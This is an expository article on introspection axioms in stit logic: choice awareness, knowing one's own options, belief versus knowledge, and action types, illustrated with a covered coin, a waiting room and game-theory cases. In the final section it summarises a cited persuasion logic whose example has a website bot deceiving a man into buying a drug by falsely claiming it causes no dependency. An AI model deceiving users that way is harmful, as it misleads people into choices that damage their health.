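# Introspection axioms for agents' knowledge of their own choices

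## Choices, knowledge and obligation in one model

Introspection axioms are logical principles about what an agent knows or believes about itself. The familiar ones concern the agent's own mind, while others concern its actions. For example, one familiar axiom says that if an agent believes something, it also believes that it believes it. In the case of actions, an agent placing a bet may know which bet it is placing and which others it could place without knowing whether the bet is right. A logic can therefore assume that agents have one of these kinds of knowledge without assuming that they have the others.

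Introspection axioms start to matter when duty or blame depends on knowledge. In *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019) hold that a doctor who ought to stop a patient's bleeding, but does not know how, should be excused. Stating that precisely requires a single formal language for what an agent does, knows and ought to do. Most research in this area uses stit logic (short for "seeing to it that"), a modal logic of agency that Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu developed. In *Doing Without Action Types*, Duijf, Broersen and colleagues (2021) trace its underlying theory of branching time to Arthur Prior and Richmond Thomason, who worked it out from the 1960s on.

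### The covered coin

A coin lies heads up or tails up under a cup, where an agent, α, cannot see it. α can bet on heads, bet on tails, or refrain from betting. John Horty based several puzzles about obligation on this situation, which is enough to introduce the whole formalism even without any money involved.

A branching-time model consists of moments, ordered from earlier to later, at which the world may go on in more than one way. A history is one complete course of events through these moments, including the future as well as the past. Histories can split going forward but never going backward, so every moment has a single past and usually several futures.

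Let m1 and m2 be the moments at which α is about to act, with the coin heads up at m1 and tails up at m2. If we ignore what happens after the bet, three histories run through each moment, one for each action α can take.

| Index | Coin | What α does | Choice cell | Is the bet correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1/h1 | heads | bets heads | {h1} | yes |
| m1/h2 | heads | bets tails | {h2} | no |
| m1/h3 | heads | refrains | {h3} | no bet |
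| m2/h4 | tails | bets heads | {h4} | no |
| m2/h5 | tails | bets tails | {h5} | yes |
| m2/h6 | tails | refrains | {h6} | no bet |

Each entry in the left-hand column pairs a moment with a history that runs through it. Such a pair is an index, and formulas are true or false at indices. At m1 it is still open whether α bets heads, so "α bets heads" has no truth value at m1 alone. It is true at m1/h1 and false at m1/h2.

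In Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's version, m1 and m2 both follow from an earlier moment at which a second agent places the coin, but here they are in separate trees. Duijf and colleagues point out that a model that includes knowledge may be better thought of as a forest of separate trees, since an agent can be uncertain about the past as well as the future. Nothing below depends on whether an earlier moment connects m1 and m2.

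Betting heads is something α can do at m1 and also at m2. That repeatable kind of action is an option. The histories still possible at a moment once α takes the option there form its choice cell, so one option has different cells at different moments: betting heads has the cell {h1} at m1 and {h4} at m2. The choice set is the set of all options open to α in a situation, and here it is the same at both moments: bet heads, bet tails, refrain. (Refraining counts as an option like any other.)

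The older stit semantics had only the cells. An action was a set of histories, and nothing in the model represented that α does "the same thing" on h1 and on h4. Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, added repeatable kinds of action, which they called "action types". Duijf and colleagues argue that the same analysis of ability is possible without action types, by relying on the knowledge relation instead.

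The cells must meet two conditions. First, the cells at any moment partition the histories running through it, so every history lies in exactly one of α's cells and α does exactly one thing on it. Second, histories that have not yet divided at a moment must lie in the same cell there. Suppose that after betting heads at m1, α will drink either tea or coffee. Then h1 later splits in two, and both branches must lie in the same cell at m1, because the bet cannot already decide the drink. Each cell would hold several histories in a model with that much detail, but holds only one here because the example stops at the bet.

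### Settled facts and seeing to it

The operator □ picks out what no longer depends on how things go from the present moment:

□φ is true at m/h if and only if φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ through m.

van Berkel and Lyon (2020), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, read □φ as "currently, φ is settled true". Its dual ◇φ, short for ¬□¬φ, means that φ can still become actual. Write *heads* for "the coin lies heads up" and *bet-heads* for "α bets heads". At every index of m1, □*heads* is true and □*bet-heads* is false, while ◇*bet-heads* is true.

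The agency operator looks only at the histories that α's own choice leaves open:

[α]φ is true at m/h if and only if φ is true at m/h′ for every h′ in the same choice cell of α as h.

So α sees to it that φ when the option it takes guarantees φ. Let *correct* stand for "α bets, and the bet matches the coin". At m1/h1 the cell is {h1} and *correct* is true there, so [α]*correct* is true. α sees to it that its bet is correct even though it is guessing. This is the intended result, because [α] is causal and doesn't involve knowledge. Duijf and colleagues give the example of someone told to pick a card from a face-down deck. That person is able, in the causal sense, to pick the queen of diamonds, because picking that card is one of the available actions. The formula for this kind of ability is ◇[α]φ.

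A less welcome consequence is that [α]*heads* is also true at m1/h1, so α "sees to it" that the coin is heads up even though it already was. Whatever is settled holds on every history through the moment, and therefore throughout every cell, so □φ → [α]φ is valid. This operator is called the "Chellas stit", after Brian Chellas. The stricter deliberative stit also requires that φ not be settled, so on that reading α does not see to it that the coin is heads up. The logics of knowledge and obligation discussed here use the Chellas version, whose axioms are simpler, but "sees to it" then has to be read as "guarantees", which does not imply that α made a difference.

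With more than one agent in the model, each has its own cells, and stit logic requires them to be independent. This means that the cells in any selection of one cell per agent at a moment must have at least one history in common. In a version of the story where a second agent, β, lays the coin at the same moment as α bets, all six histories run through that moment. β's cells are {h1, h2, h3} for laying heads and {h4, h5, h6} for laying tails. α's are {h1, h4} for betting heads, {h2, h5} for betting tails and {h3, h6} for refraining. Each of β's cells overlaps each of α's in exactly one history, so the condition holds. If h5 were removed, it would fail, because β could prevent α from betting tails at that moment by laying tails.

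For two agents the corresponding axiom is

◇[α]φ ∧ ◇[β]ψ → ◇([α]φ ∧ [β]ψ).

If α can guarantee φ, then β cannot guarantee ¬φ at the same moment; otherwise the axiom would imply that both φ and ¬φ hold at some index. The condition applies only to simultaneous choices, so an agent can still limit what another will be able to do later.

The change of story also alters what α brings about. On h1, α still bets heads and the bet is still correct, but the cell containing h1 now also contains h4, where the same bet is wrong, so [α]*correct* is false. In the original story, the coin was fixed before α moved, so α's bet alone determined whether it was correct, whereas now the result also depends on β.

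### Knowledge and belief

Back to the covered coin. For knowledge the model needs a relation ∼_α between indices, where m/h ∼_α m′/h′ means that α cannot tell the two apart. All the indices that α cannot tell apart from the actual one make up its information set. Then

K_α φ is true at m/h if and only if φ is true at every m′/h′ with m/h ∼_α m′/h′.

Because of the cup, α cannot tell taking an option with the coin heads up from taking the same option with the coin tails up. So ∼_α links at least m1/h1 with m2/h4, m1/h2 with m2/h5, and m1/h3 with m2/h6. These links are enough to make K_α *heads* false everywhere and to show that the order of the operators matters. K_α ◇[α]*correct* is true at all six indices, because at either moment one of the two bets is right. ◇K_α [α]*correct* is false at all six, because α has no option that it would know to be right while taking it. The EASSS summer-school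 slides *Logics of agency* (2018) use the same pair of formulas for a blind woman at a light switch, who knows that either flipping the switch or leaving it alone will result in light but does not know how to get light.

Belief works the same way with a different relation. Let R_α lead from each index to the indices compatible with what α believes there. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, give the usual clause, which carries over directly to indices:

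B_α φ is true at m/h if and only if φ is true at every index to which R_α leads from m/h.

The standard axioms for knowledge form the system S5, and those for belief form KD45. Both systems also include the rule that an agent knows, or believes, every theorem.

| Axiom | Knowledge (S5) | Belief (KD45) |
|---|---|---|
| K, closure under known or believed implication | K_α(φ → ψ) → (K_α φ → K_α ψ) | B_α(φ → ψ) → (B_α φ → B_α ψ) |
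| T, truth | K_α φ → φ | none |
| D, consistency | follows from T | B_α φ → ¬B_α ¬φ |
| 4, positive introspection | K_α φ → K_α K_α φ | B_α φ → B_α B_α φ |
| 5, negative introspection | ¬K_α φ → K_α ¬K_α φ | ¬B_α φ → B_α ¬B_α φ |

Knowledge obeys S5 because the indistinguishability relation ∼_α is an equivalence relation (reflexive, symmetric and transitive). The operators □ and [α] also obey S5, because "running through the same moment" and "lying in the same choice cell" are equivalence relations.

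Belief does not satisfy T. Suppose α is convinced that coins under cups are always heads up, so that R_α leads from every index only to the indices of m1. At m2, α then wrongly believes *heads*. But α still cannot believe both *heads* and its negation, by D, provided R_α leads from every index to at least one index.

Positive introspection for belief means that whenever α believes something, it believes that it believes it. Negative introspection means that whenever α lacks a belief, it believes that it lacks it. Positive introspection holds if R_α is transitive, meaning that wherever it leads in two steps, it also leads in one. If α believes φ at w, then φ holds at every index one step from w, and therefore at every index two steps from w. Then α believes φ at every index compatible with its beliefs at w, so B_α B_α φ holds at w. Negative introspection holds if R_α is euclidean, meaning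 that if it leads from w to both v and u, it also leads from v to u. If α does not believe φ at w, then φ is false at some index u compatible with its beliefs at w. R_α leads to u from every index v compatible with those beliefs, so α does not believe φ at any such v, and B_α ¬B_α φ holds at w.

These principles matter when norms refer to beliefs. Engesser and Ciabattoni describe an autonomous car under the norm that it must not move right if it cannot rule out a cyclist on that side. Suppose the car cannot rule out a cyclist and believes that the norm is in force. By negative introspection, it believes that it cannot rule one out, and so it believes that moving right is forbidden. Without introspection, that conclusion would not follow. Engesser and Ciabattoni call both principles controversial but defend them for artificial agents, assuming that each agent has a consistent belief base,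 full access to it and the ability to reason perfectly about it. Negative introspection seems especially demanding for people, since they would have to recognise every belief they lack.

*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) obtains introspection differently, by defining belief in terms of probability. An agent α believes φ when φ has probability 1 given α's information set. Because α has the same information set at every index in that set, α also has the same beliefs at each of them, and so knows what it believes.

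### Obligation

Horty's account of obligation adds a ranking, based on payoffs, of the options open to an agent at a moment. An agent ought to see to whatever all its best options bring about. In symbols, ⊙[α]φ is true at m/h if and only if φ is true at m/h′ for every h′ in every best choice cell of α at m. If both bets were best at m1 and refraining were worse, α would be obliged to bet but not obliged to bet heads, since only one of the two best options does that.

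The history h appears only on the left, so α's obligations at a moment are settled, whatever it goes on to do. They also don't depend on what α knows. If the correct bet is the single best option, α ought to bet heads at m1 and tails at m2, but it cannot know which of these obligations it has.

### What α knows about its own bet

The cup fixed three links between indices. It did not fix whether there are any more.

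One way to model α's knowledge is with three information sets: {m1/h1, m2/h4}, where it bets heads, {m1/h2, m2/h5}, where it bets tails, and {m1/h3, m2/h6}, where it refrains. At m1/h1 α then knows that it is betting heads but not which side of the coin is up. Another way is to link all six indices into a single information set. Then α at m1/h1 cannot exclude m1/h2, where it bets tails, so K_α *bet-heads* is false. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen discuss both models. They attribute the single set to Horty and observe that with it α never knowingly bets heads, bets tails or refrains. They use the three sets in their own solution to his puzzles. Both relations are equivalence relations, so both satisfy S5, and S5 gives no basis for choosing between them.

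Part of the difference is about time. *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (2019) distinguishes *ex ante* knowledge, which an agent has before it acts, from *ex interim* knowledge, which it has while acting. A single set fits α while it is still deciding, and three sets fit it as it places its bet. Even then, the axioms do not guarantee that α knows which bet it is placing.

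The gap is wider for belief. Let R_α lead from every index only to m1/h2 and m2/h5. This relation is serial, transitive and euclidean, so all of KD45 holds. At m1/h1, α bets heads, believes that it is betting tails, and believes that it believes this. α still satisfies the introspection axioms, because they constrain only its beliefs about its own beliefs, not its beliefs about its bets. Excluding such an agent requires a further condition, choice awareness, which ties what α believes to the option it is actually taking.

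## Knowing which option one is taking

Write does(a) for "α takes option a". For knowledge, choice awareness is the axiom

does(a) → K_α does(a),

with one instance for every option a. For belief, B_α replaces K_α:

does(a) → B_α does(a).

The matching condition on models is that α takes the same option at every index compatible with what it knows or believes. This follows from the truth conditions. If α takes a at m/h, the axiom holds there just in case does(a) is true, and so α takes a, at every index to which the relation leads from m/h. For knowledge, this means that no information set may contain two indices at which α takes different options. The covered coin with three information sets meets this condition, but the version with a single set does not, because α bets heads at some of its indices, bets tails at others and refrains at the rest.

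An agent with choice awareness also knows which options it is not taking. If α is not refraining, it is betting heads or betting tails. It knows which of these it is doing, and therefore knows that it isn't refraining.

### Knowing the option but not the result

The axiom requires a name for each option, and the basic stit language has none. The formula [α]φ → K_α [α]φ avoids the need for names, but it is much too strong because it requires α to know about everything it sees to. At m1/h1, α bets heads on a coin lying heads up, so [α]*correct* is true. α knows that it is betting heads, but it cannot tell this index from m2/h4, where the same bet is wrong, so K_α [α]*correct* is false.

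The formula would also give α knowledge that has nothing to do with its bet:

□φ → [α]φ → K_α [α]φ → K_α φ.

The first step is valid for the Chellas stit, the second is the proposed axiom, and the third holds because whatever α sees to is true. So α would know every settled fact, including which side of the coin under the cup is up. Switching to the deliberative stit blocks this derivation, since α then doesn't see to what is already settled. The counterexample remains, though, because at m1 it is still open whether α's bet will be correct.

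*Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* uses a bomb squad to illustrate the same gap between knowing which option one is taking and knowing what it will bring about. Luther and Benji must each cut one of two wires on their own bombs at the same time. The red wire is the right one if their colleague Ethan has activated that bomb's fail-safe, and otherwise the green one is. Their radios have failed, so Ethan can't tell them that he has activated only Benji's. Luther cuts the red wire and his bomb goes off. He knows that he is cutting the red wire, but at that moment he has no way of knowingly setting off the bomb. In a second version, Luther is secretly working for the terrorists, finds out what Ethan did, and deliberately cuts the red wire. He takes the same option with the same result. Choice awareness holds in both versions, but he knows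 what the option will bring about only in the second.

Luther knows which wire he is cutting. Game theorists call this "knowledge of one's own action". Ramírez Abarca and Broersen assume it in this example but do not require it of every model, because they want to represent agents' uncertainty about the nature of their own actions as well as about the effects.

### Why these beliefs cannot be false

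KD45 allows false beliefs, but with choice awareness α cannot be wrong about which option it is taking, provided that it takes exactly one option and that its beliefs are consistent. In symbols, B_α does(a) → does(a). The proof is short:

1. Suppose α believes that it is taking a, but is not taking a.
2. Since α takes exactly one option, it is taking some other option b.
3. By choice awareness, α believes that it is taking b.
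4. Taking b excludes taking a, and α believes what follows from its beliefs, so it believes that it is not taking a.
5. α now believes both that it is taking a and that it isn't, which axiom D rules out.

Bonanno (2015), in *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, proves this for the players of a game. The players can still have false beliefs about each other's choices.

Both provisos are necessary. Without D, α could believe everything, including falsehoods about which option it is taking. To see why α must take exactly one option, suppose whistling and betting heads were both options and α could do both at once. α bets heads without whistling, but in the only situation compatible with its beliefs, it does both. It is aware of everything it is doing and also falsely believes it is whistling. Choice cells exclude this case because they never overlap.

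The proof shows that choice awareness requires α both to have a belief about which option it is taking and to be right about it. Infallibility, B_α does(a) → does(a), is only the second requirement. An agent with no belief about which option it is taking has no false ones, so it is infallible but lacks choice awareness. If α is infallible and always believes that it is taking some particular option, choice awareness follows, because that belief must be true and α takes only one option.

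### Choice awareness and introspection

The last proof didn't use positive or negative introspection, and neither of them implies choice awareness. The earlier example of the agent who bets heads while believing that it is betting tails shows this, and it can be modelled with two worlds, w and v. α takes option a at w and option b at v, and R_α leads from both worlds only to v.

R_α is serial, since it leads somewhere from each world. It is transitive, since going from w to v and then on to v ends at a world already one step from w. It is euclidean, since R_α leads only to v, and v leads to itself. All of KD45 therefore holds. But at w, α takes a and believes that it is taking b. So does(a) → B_α does(a) is false at w, although both introspection axioms hold in the model, and it cannot be derived from them.

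An agent that is wrong about which option it is taking can also be wrong about whether it is complying with a norm. The basic models of Engesser and Ciabattoni require KD45 and that a conditional norm takes effect when its condition holds, but neither requirement ties an agent's beliefs to what it is doing. The car from their example could have perfect insight into its own beliefs, believe that moving right is forbidden, and still move right while believing that it is staying in its lane.

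In the other direction, choice awareness implies some introspection. Suppose α believes that it is taking a. Since choice awareness is an axiom, α also believes does(a) → B_α does(a), so it believes that it believes that it is taking a. Now suppose α does not believe that it is taking a. By choice awareness it isn't taking a, so it is taking some other option b. At every index compatible with its beliefs, α takes b and believes that it does, so by D it doesn't believe that it is taking a. α therefore believes that it lacks this belief. Consistency and choice awareness thus give full introspection about one's own options without axioms 4 and 5, but not about other matters, such as whether α believes that the coin is heads up.

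### The condition in game theory

Game theorists used choice awareness before stit logicians did. A model of a game specifies which strategies the players choose at each possible world and gives each player an accessibility relation. Bonanno traces such models in game theory to Robert Aumann's 1976 work, and the first systematic analysis using belief rather than knowledge to Robert Stalnaker's 1994 and 1996 papers. In Bonanno's own models, a player's strategy must be the same at every world that the player considers possible. The corresponding axiom is does(a) → B_α does(a). Two other axioms together require each player to choose exactly one strategy.

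The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) has a two-player counterpart to the covered coin with a single information set. Ann can choose up or down and Bob can choose left or right, which gives four worlds, one for each combination. If Ann's information set contains all four, she never knows that she is choosing up. The encyclopedia treats this as an *ex ante* model, and adding the condition makes it an *ex interim* one. Whether she could already know her choice while still deliberating is a separate and disputed question. Once a player has decided, the encyclopedia treats her information about her own choice as "hard": true, fully introspective and immune to revision. The belief axiom requires less, since it does not concern how α would respond to new evidence.

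Game theorists use the condition because they want to judge whether a choice is rational given the player's beliefs. Bonanno calls a strategy rational if no other strategy would give the player a higher payoff against every combination of the others' choices that she considers possible. In one world of his main example, Player 1 chooses A, correctly believes that she is choosing it, and believes that Player 2 is choosing e. Her choice is rational because A gives her a payoff of 6 against e and no other strategy gives her more than 5. But her belief about Player 2 is false. Player 2 is choosing g, so A gives her only 4, and C would have given her 6.

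It also follows that a player chooses rationally exactly when she believes she does. At every world she considers possible, she has her actual strategy and, because of introspection, her actual beliefs. Whether her strategy is rational depends only on these, so it is rational at those worlds exactly when it is rational at the actual one. This would fail without choice awareness. Suppose α is convinced the coin is tails up and that it is betting tails, but is actually betting heads. It believes it is choosing rationally, but by Bonanno's definition it isn't.

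The condition becomes more complicated when players move in turn. Suppose that Ann will in fact choose a if play reaches a certain point. Bonanno's basic requirement is that she believes the conditional "if play reaches this point, I choose a". If she is certain that play won't get there, she believes this trivially, and could equally believe that she would choose b. If play does get there, she has to revise her beliefs, and the requirement allows her revised beliefs to be wrong about her own move. A stronger condition on conditional belief rules this out by requiring Ann to believe, on the supposition that play reaches the point, that she chooses a. The basic and stronger conditions don't differ for a single simultaneous choice.

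Because the condition applies at every world, it also affects what players know about each other. In the encyclopedia's example, Bob knows at every world that Ann knows whether she has chosen up. This follows without a separate assumption about Bob, because the model has no world where Ann lacks this knowledge, so Bob cannot consider such a world possible. If choice awareness is an axiom for all players, it is therefore common knowledge that they all know what they are doing. One has to restrict the axiom to some worlds, or to some players, to represent Bob suspecting that Ann has pressed a button without noticing which.

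### Choosing who knows whose strategy

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) makes this kind of knowledge a parameter of the model, called an "information perspective", which is a set of sequences of agents. If the set contains αβ, then α knows β's strategy. If it contains αβγ, then α knows that β knows γ's strategy. The set can be infinite, so it can also represent common knowledge of a strategy. Most earlier logics of strategic reasoning had assumed either that agents know nothing about each other's strategies or that everyone knows everyone's.

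An agent's knowledge of its own strategy cannot be adjusted in this way. Sequences may not contain the same agent twice in a row, so αα cannot be an entry, and the definitions count α among the agents whose strategies α knows.

Even so, this stipulation differs from choice awareness. In their logic a strategy assigns an action to every possible record of play so far, and it may assign different actions to records that the agent cannot tell apart. For the covered coin, one such strategy is "bet on whichever side is up". α knows that this is its strategy but can't see the coin, so it doesn't know whether it is about to bet heads or tails. A person could not deliberately follow this strategy, and many logics exclude such strategies for that reason. Choice awareness follows from knowledge of one's strategy only if the strategy prescribes the same action in all situations the agent cannot distinguish.

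Sierra Miranda and Studer's logic also contains a natural case where choice awareness holds but negative introspection fails. In it, α is about to do something that will make p true, and β has not learned α's strategy. β therefore doesn't know that p will be true. But β can't rule out a situation in which it has learned α's strategy and does know that p will be true, so it doesn't know that it doesn't know. β can distinguish all positions and actions in this example, so its knowledge of its own next move is unaffected. The example is consistent with the derivation of introspection above, which covered only an agent's beliefs about its own options. Sierra Miranda and Studer show that negative introspection holds in full if all strategies are common knowledge.

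### What makes two actions the same option

So far we have assumed that α can take the same option at m1 and at m2, although the option's cells at the two moments share no history. Unless something links these cells, does(a) has no meaning across moments.

Horty and Pacuit do this by labelling each choice cell with an action type, so both of the cells for betting heads carry the label "bet heads". A puzzle about ability led them to use labels. Suppose the coin sometimes lies in plain sight and sometimes under the cup. α can knowingly bet correctly only when the coin is in sight, so a formula for this kind of ability should be true in that case and false when the coin is under the cup. In their models, α may be able to distinguish one moment from another, but never two histories through the same moment. Both of the obvious formulas therefore fail, as the first two rows of the table show.

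| Formula | Model | Coin in plain sight | Covered coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| K_α ◇[α]*correct* | knowledge distinguishes only moments | true | true |
| ◇K_α [α]*correct* | knowledge distinguishes only moments | false | false |
| ◇[α kstit]*correct* | knowledge distinguishes only moments, options labelled | true | false |
| ◇K_α [α]*correct* | knowledge also distinguishes α's options | true | false |

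The second formula fails even for the visible coin, because α cannot tell the history on which it bets correctly from the one on which it doesn't. Horty and Pacuit therefore introduced a new operator, [α kstit]φ, where the k stands for knowledge. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) reads it as "α executes an action type that she knows to guarantee φ". The formula is true at m/h exactly when the option with the same label as α's option at m/h guarantees φ at every moment that α cannot distinguish from m. The 2022 paper still treats the logical form of this kind of ability as an open question.

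The drawback is that choice awareness fails wherever α has more than one option. If α cannot tell any of the histories through m1 apart, it cannot know that it is betting heads rather than tails. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen object to this in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019). They also object to choice-set preservation, the requirement that moments α cannot tell apart offer the same types, and to the language needing a special propositional constant for each type to express taking an option.

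I think the first objection is slightly too harsh, since something like choice awareness survives in the new operator.

Whenever α takes option a, [α kstit]does(a) is true, because the test for [α kstit] holds α's option fixed while moving between moments. In these models, K_α represents what α knows regardless of its choice, and [α kstit] also takes the choice into account. The models therefore still represent α's awareness of which option it is taking, but as a property of the special operator [α kstit] and not of knowledge.

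Duijf and colleagues respond that the knowledge relation is at fault and that labels are unnecessary. They take a labelled model and keep the link between two indices only if α takes the same option at both. For the covered coin, this splits the single information set into the three sets with which choice awareness holds. For the visible coin, it puts every index in its own set. The ordinary formula ◇K_α [α]*correct* then gives the right answer in both cases, as the last row of the table shows. More generally, they prove that for any φ without knowledge operators, [α kstit]φ is true in a labelled model that meets Horty and Pacuit's conditions exactly when K_α [α]φ is true in the transformed model. The transformed model also preserves what α knew regardless of its choice, now expressed as K_α □φ, which means that α knows φ to be settled.

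In their example, α can draw any card from a face-down deck that contains the queen of diamonds. Ignoring the order of the other cards, there are 52 moments, one for each place where the queen might be, and 52 cards to take at each, which makes 2,704 indices. With choice awareness, α has 52 information sets, one for each position from which it can draw. Each set contains 52 indices, and α draws the queen at only one of them. Since some card is always the queen, ◇[α]*queen* is true everywhere and α has the causal ability to draw it, but α lacks the epistemic ability because ◇K_α [α]*queen* is true nowhere.

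Now suppose we give the label "draw the queen" both to taking the third card when the queen is third and to taking the seventeenth when she is seventeenth. The definition of a labelled model allows this. But if "draw the queen" is an option, choice awareness implies that α knows when it is taking it, which is absurd with the cards face down. The labels have to follow what α can recognise, such as the position of a card. Duijf and colleagues argue that labels by themselves therefore explain very little, because we still need to know why two actions deserve the same one. In their account, an action type is available to an agent only if the agent can knowingly perform it. Drawing the queen is then something α can bring about, but not one of its options.

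Dropping the labels has technical advantages too. K_α and [α] are both S5 operators, and Duijf and colleagues show that a finite set of axioms is sound and complete for their combination. The account is also easier to extend to groups, since stit logic already has group agency and epistemic logic has several kinds of group knowledge. With labels, one would first have to work out what types of action a group can perform.

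The disadvantage is that the knowledge relation now serves two purposes, which can be confused, as the covered coin example shows. Suppose that, instead of the two indices where α bets heads, we link the two where it bets correctly (m1/h1 and m2/h5), and also the two where it bets incorrectly (m1/h2 and m2/h4). This is still an equivalence relation, so S5 holds, but ◇K_α [α]*correct* is now true, meaning that α can knowingly win without seeing the coin. This model would fit a betting machine with one button for "whichever side is up" and another for "the other side", but it is wrong for an agent whose options are heads and tails. The moments, histories and choice cells are the same in both cases.

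If we label α's options as betting heads and betting tails, choice awareness rules out the second relation. Without labels, we have to specify the right relation ourselves when we build the model. We can still add the atom *bet-heads* and require *bet-heads* → K_α *bet-heads*, and do the same for every other option, but those atoms then serve as labels. So Duijf and colleagues' result means we can analyse ability without types, but stating choice awareness as a general axiom still requires some way of naming options.

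## Believing that the right options are open

Choice awareness concerns only the option α is taking. An agent can know that it is betting heads and still be wrong about what else it could do. It may not realise that it is free to refrain, or it may think it could double the stake when the rules don't allow that. Excluding these mistakes takes a separate condition, choice-set preservation:

if v is compatible with α's beliefs at w, then α has the same options at v as at w.

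Here w and v are indices. The formula ◇does(a) expresses that option a is open, meaning α takes a on at least one history through the moment. "Choice-set preservation" is a descriptive, nonstandard name. Logicians usually state the condition for knowledge.

### Overlooked and imagined options

Having the same options at w and v amounts to two inclusions, and each has its own axiom.

| Half | If v is compatible with α's beliefs at w, then | Axiom |
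|---|---|---|
| No overlooking | every option open at w is open at v | ◇does(a) → B_α ◇does(a) |
| No imagining | every option open at v is open at w | ¬◇does(a) → B_α ¬◇does(a) |

The match follows from the truth condition for belief. B_α ◇does(a) is true at w exactly when a is open at every index compatible with α's beliefs at w. The no-overlooking axiom therefore holds at w for all options exactly when every option α has at w is also open at all of those indices. The same argument with ¬◇does(a) gives the other half.

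Suppose α is sitting in a waiting room. If the door is unlocked and α thinks it is locked, α overlooks the option of leaving. If the door is locked and α thinks it is unlocked, α imagines having that option.

Being unsure also violates no overlooking. If the door is unlocked and α wonders whether it is, then α doesn't believe that leaving is open. Given KD45, either half alone implies that α has a definite opinion about every option. Let v and u both be compatible with α's beliefs at w. Since R_α is euclidean, it relates v to u and u to v. By no overlooking, every option open at v is open at u and vice versa, so v and u have the same options. No imagining gives the same result. An agent that satisfies only one half therefore still has a single list of options in mind, but the list may include options that aren't open (if only no overlooking holds) or omit some that are (if only no imagining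 holds).

A more modest principle, B_α ◇does(a) → ◇does(a), allows for doubt and requires only that α never falsely believes that an option is open. It follows from No imagining by axiom D, since an agent that believes a is closed cannot also believe that a is open. Someone who doesn't know whether the door is locked satisfies the modest principle but neither half of the full condition.

α can also overlook an option because it has never thought of it. A traveller who has missed the last bus may pay for a taxi without it crossing her mind that she could walk. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, separates this from uncertainty: an uncertain agent can conceive of something but doesn't know whether it is so, while an unaware agent doesn't have it in mind at all. One tradition in economics defines an agent as unaware of something if she doesn't know it and also doesn't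 know that she doesn't know it. On that definition, no agent whose knowledge obeys S5 is ever unaware of anything, because negative introspection gives her knowledge of everything she fails to know.

Holliday rejects the definition because it classifies overconfidence as unawareness. An investor who wrongly believes he knows that a firm is profitable doesn't know it, and doesn't know that he doesn't know it. The definition therefore counts him as unaware of the firm's profitability, although he has it clearly in mind. Holliday instead treats awareness as a separate notion, under which being aware of something is the same as being aware of its negation.

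If believing something requires being aware of it, the "no overlooking" axiom requires α to have thought of every option it has, and the "no imagining" axiom requires it to have thought of every option it lacks. The second requirement is odder. A person who has never heard of paragliding doesn't imagine that she can paraglide from her office window, but she still violates "no imagining" because she doesn't believe that she can't. The modest principle fits her better, since it requires only that she have no false belief about whether she can.

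How often people violate the condition also depends on what counts as an option. Herzig and Troquard (2006), in *Knowing How to Play*, suggest that two actions are of the same type if they involve the same bodily movement, as when the same switch turns a light on and off. By that standard, α's option in the waiting room is to push the door. It can do this whether or not the door is locked, so its mistake is about what pushing will achieve. False beliefs about options are common when options are described by their results ("leave the room"). Describing options as movements makes such beliefs rarer but doesn't eliminate them, since someone whose leg has gone numb may believe that she can stand up when she can't.

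### Neither condition implies the other

Three small models of the waiting room show that choice awareness and choice-set preservation are independent. Each model has two moments. At m the door is unlocked and α can stay or leave, and at n it is locked and α can only stay. This gives three indices: m/h1, where α stays; m/h2, where it leaves; and n/h3, where it has to stay. The models differ only in which indices are compatible with α's beliefs at each index.

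| Model | From m/h1 to | From m/h2 to | From n/h3 to | Choice awareness | No overlooking | No imagining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confused | m/h2 | m/h2 | n/h3 | fails | holds | holds |
| Resigned | n/h3 | m/h2 | n/h3 | holds | fails | holds |
| Hopeful | m/h1 | m/h2 | m/h1 | holds | holds | fails |

All three relations are serial, transitive and euclidean, so KD45 holds in each model. In the confused model, α stays at m/h1 while believing that it is leaving, but correctly believes that both options are open. In the resigned model, α knows it is staying but wrongly thinks it has to. In the hopeful model, α stays in a locked room and knows it is staying, but wrongly thinks it could leave. The last two models show that neither half of choice-set preservation implies the other.

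The conditions partly overlap. Whatever α is doing is possible, so does(a) → ◇does(a) is valid. When an agent with choice awareness takes a, it believes that it is taking a, and so believes that a is open. It can therefore overlook only options that it isn't taking. In the resigned model, α overlooks leaving when it stays, but if it left, it would believe that leaving was open.

### When knowledge replaces belief

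For knowledge, the two halves of the condition are equivalent. If α cannot tell w from v, it also cannot tell v from w. So if every option at w must be open at v, every option at v must also be open at w. The same result follows from the S5 axioms. Suppose that ◇does(a) → K_α ◇does(a) is an axiom and that a is not open.

1. Since a is not open, α doesn't know that it is open, by axiom T.
2. By negative introspection, α knows that it doesn't know this.
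3. α also knows the axiom, by which it would know that a was open if a were open.
4. So α knows that a is not open.

For belief the argument already breaks down at the first step, because α can believe that a is open when it isn't.

In *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs*, Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues (2021) build the knowledge version into a logic of persuasion and deception. They call it a basic assumption about agents' knowledge of their abilities. In their main example, John has back pain, and a bot on a website influences him by changing his beliefs. It persuades him to buy a drug by falsely claiming that it causes no dependency. His wife Ann learns that the pills are dangerous and influences him by removing them from the closet, which takes away one of his choices.

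The assumption separates these two kinds of influence. An agent has the same available actions at every world in its information set, and the worlds it considers plausible all belong to that set, so choice-set preservation holds for belief too. The bot can deceive John about what the drug does, but nobody in this logic can deceive him about which actions are open to him. This excludes a familiar kind of lie, in which a jailer keeps a prisoner in place by telling her that an unlocked door is locked, making her overlook an option. To represent this, one would have to describe her option as pushing the door, so that the lie is about what pushing it would do. Bonnet and colleagues describe John's action in a similar way, with *take* leading to his having ingested the drug only if he has some.

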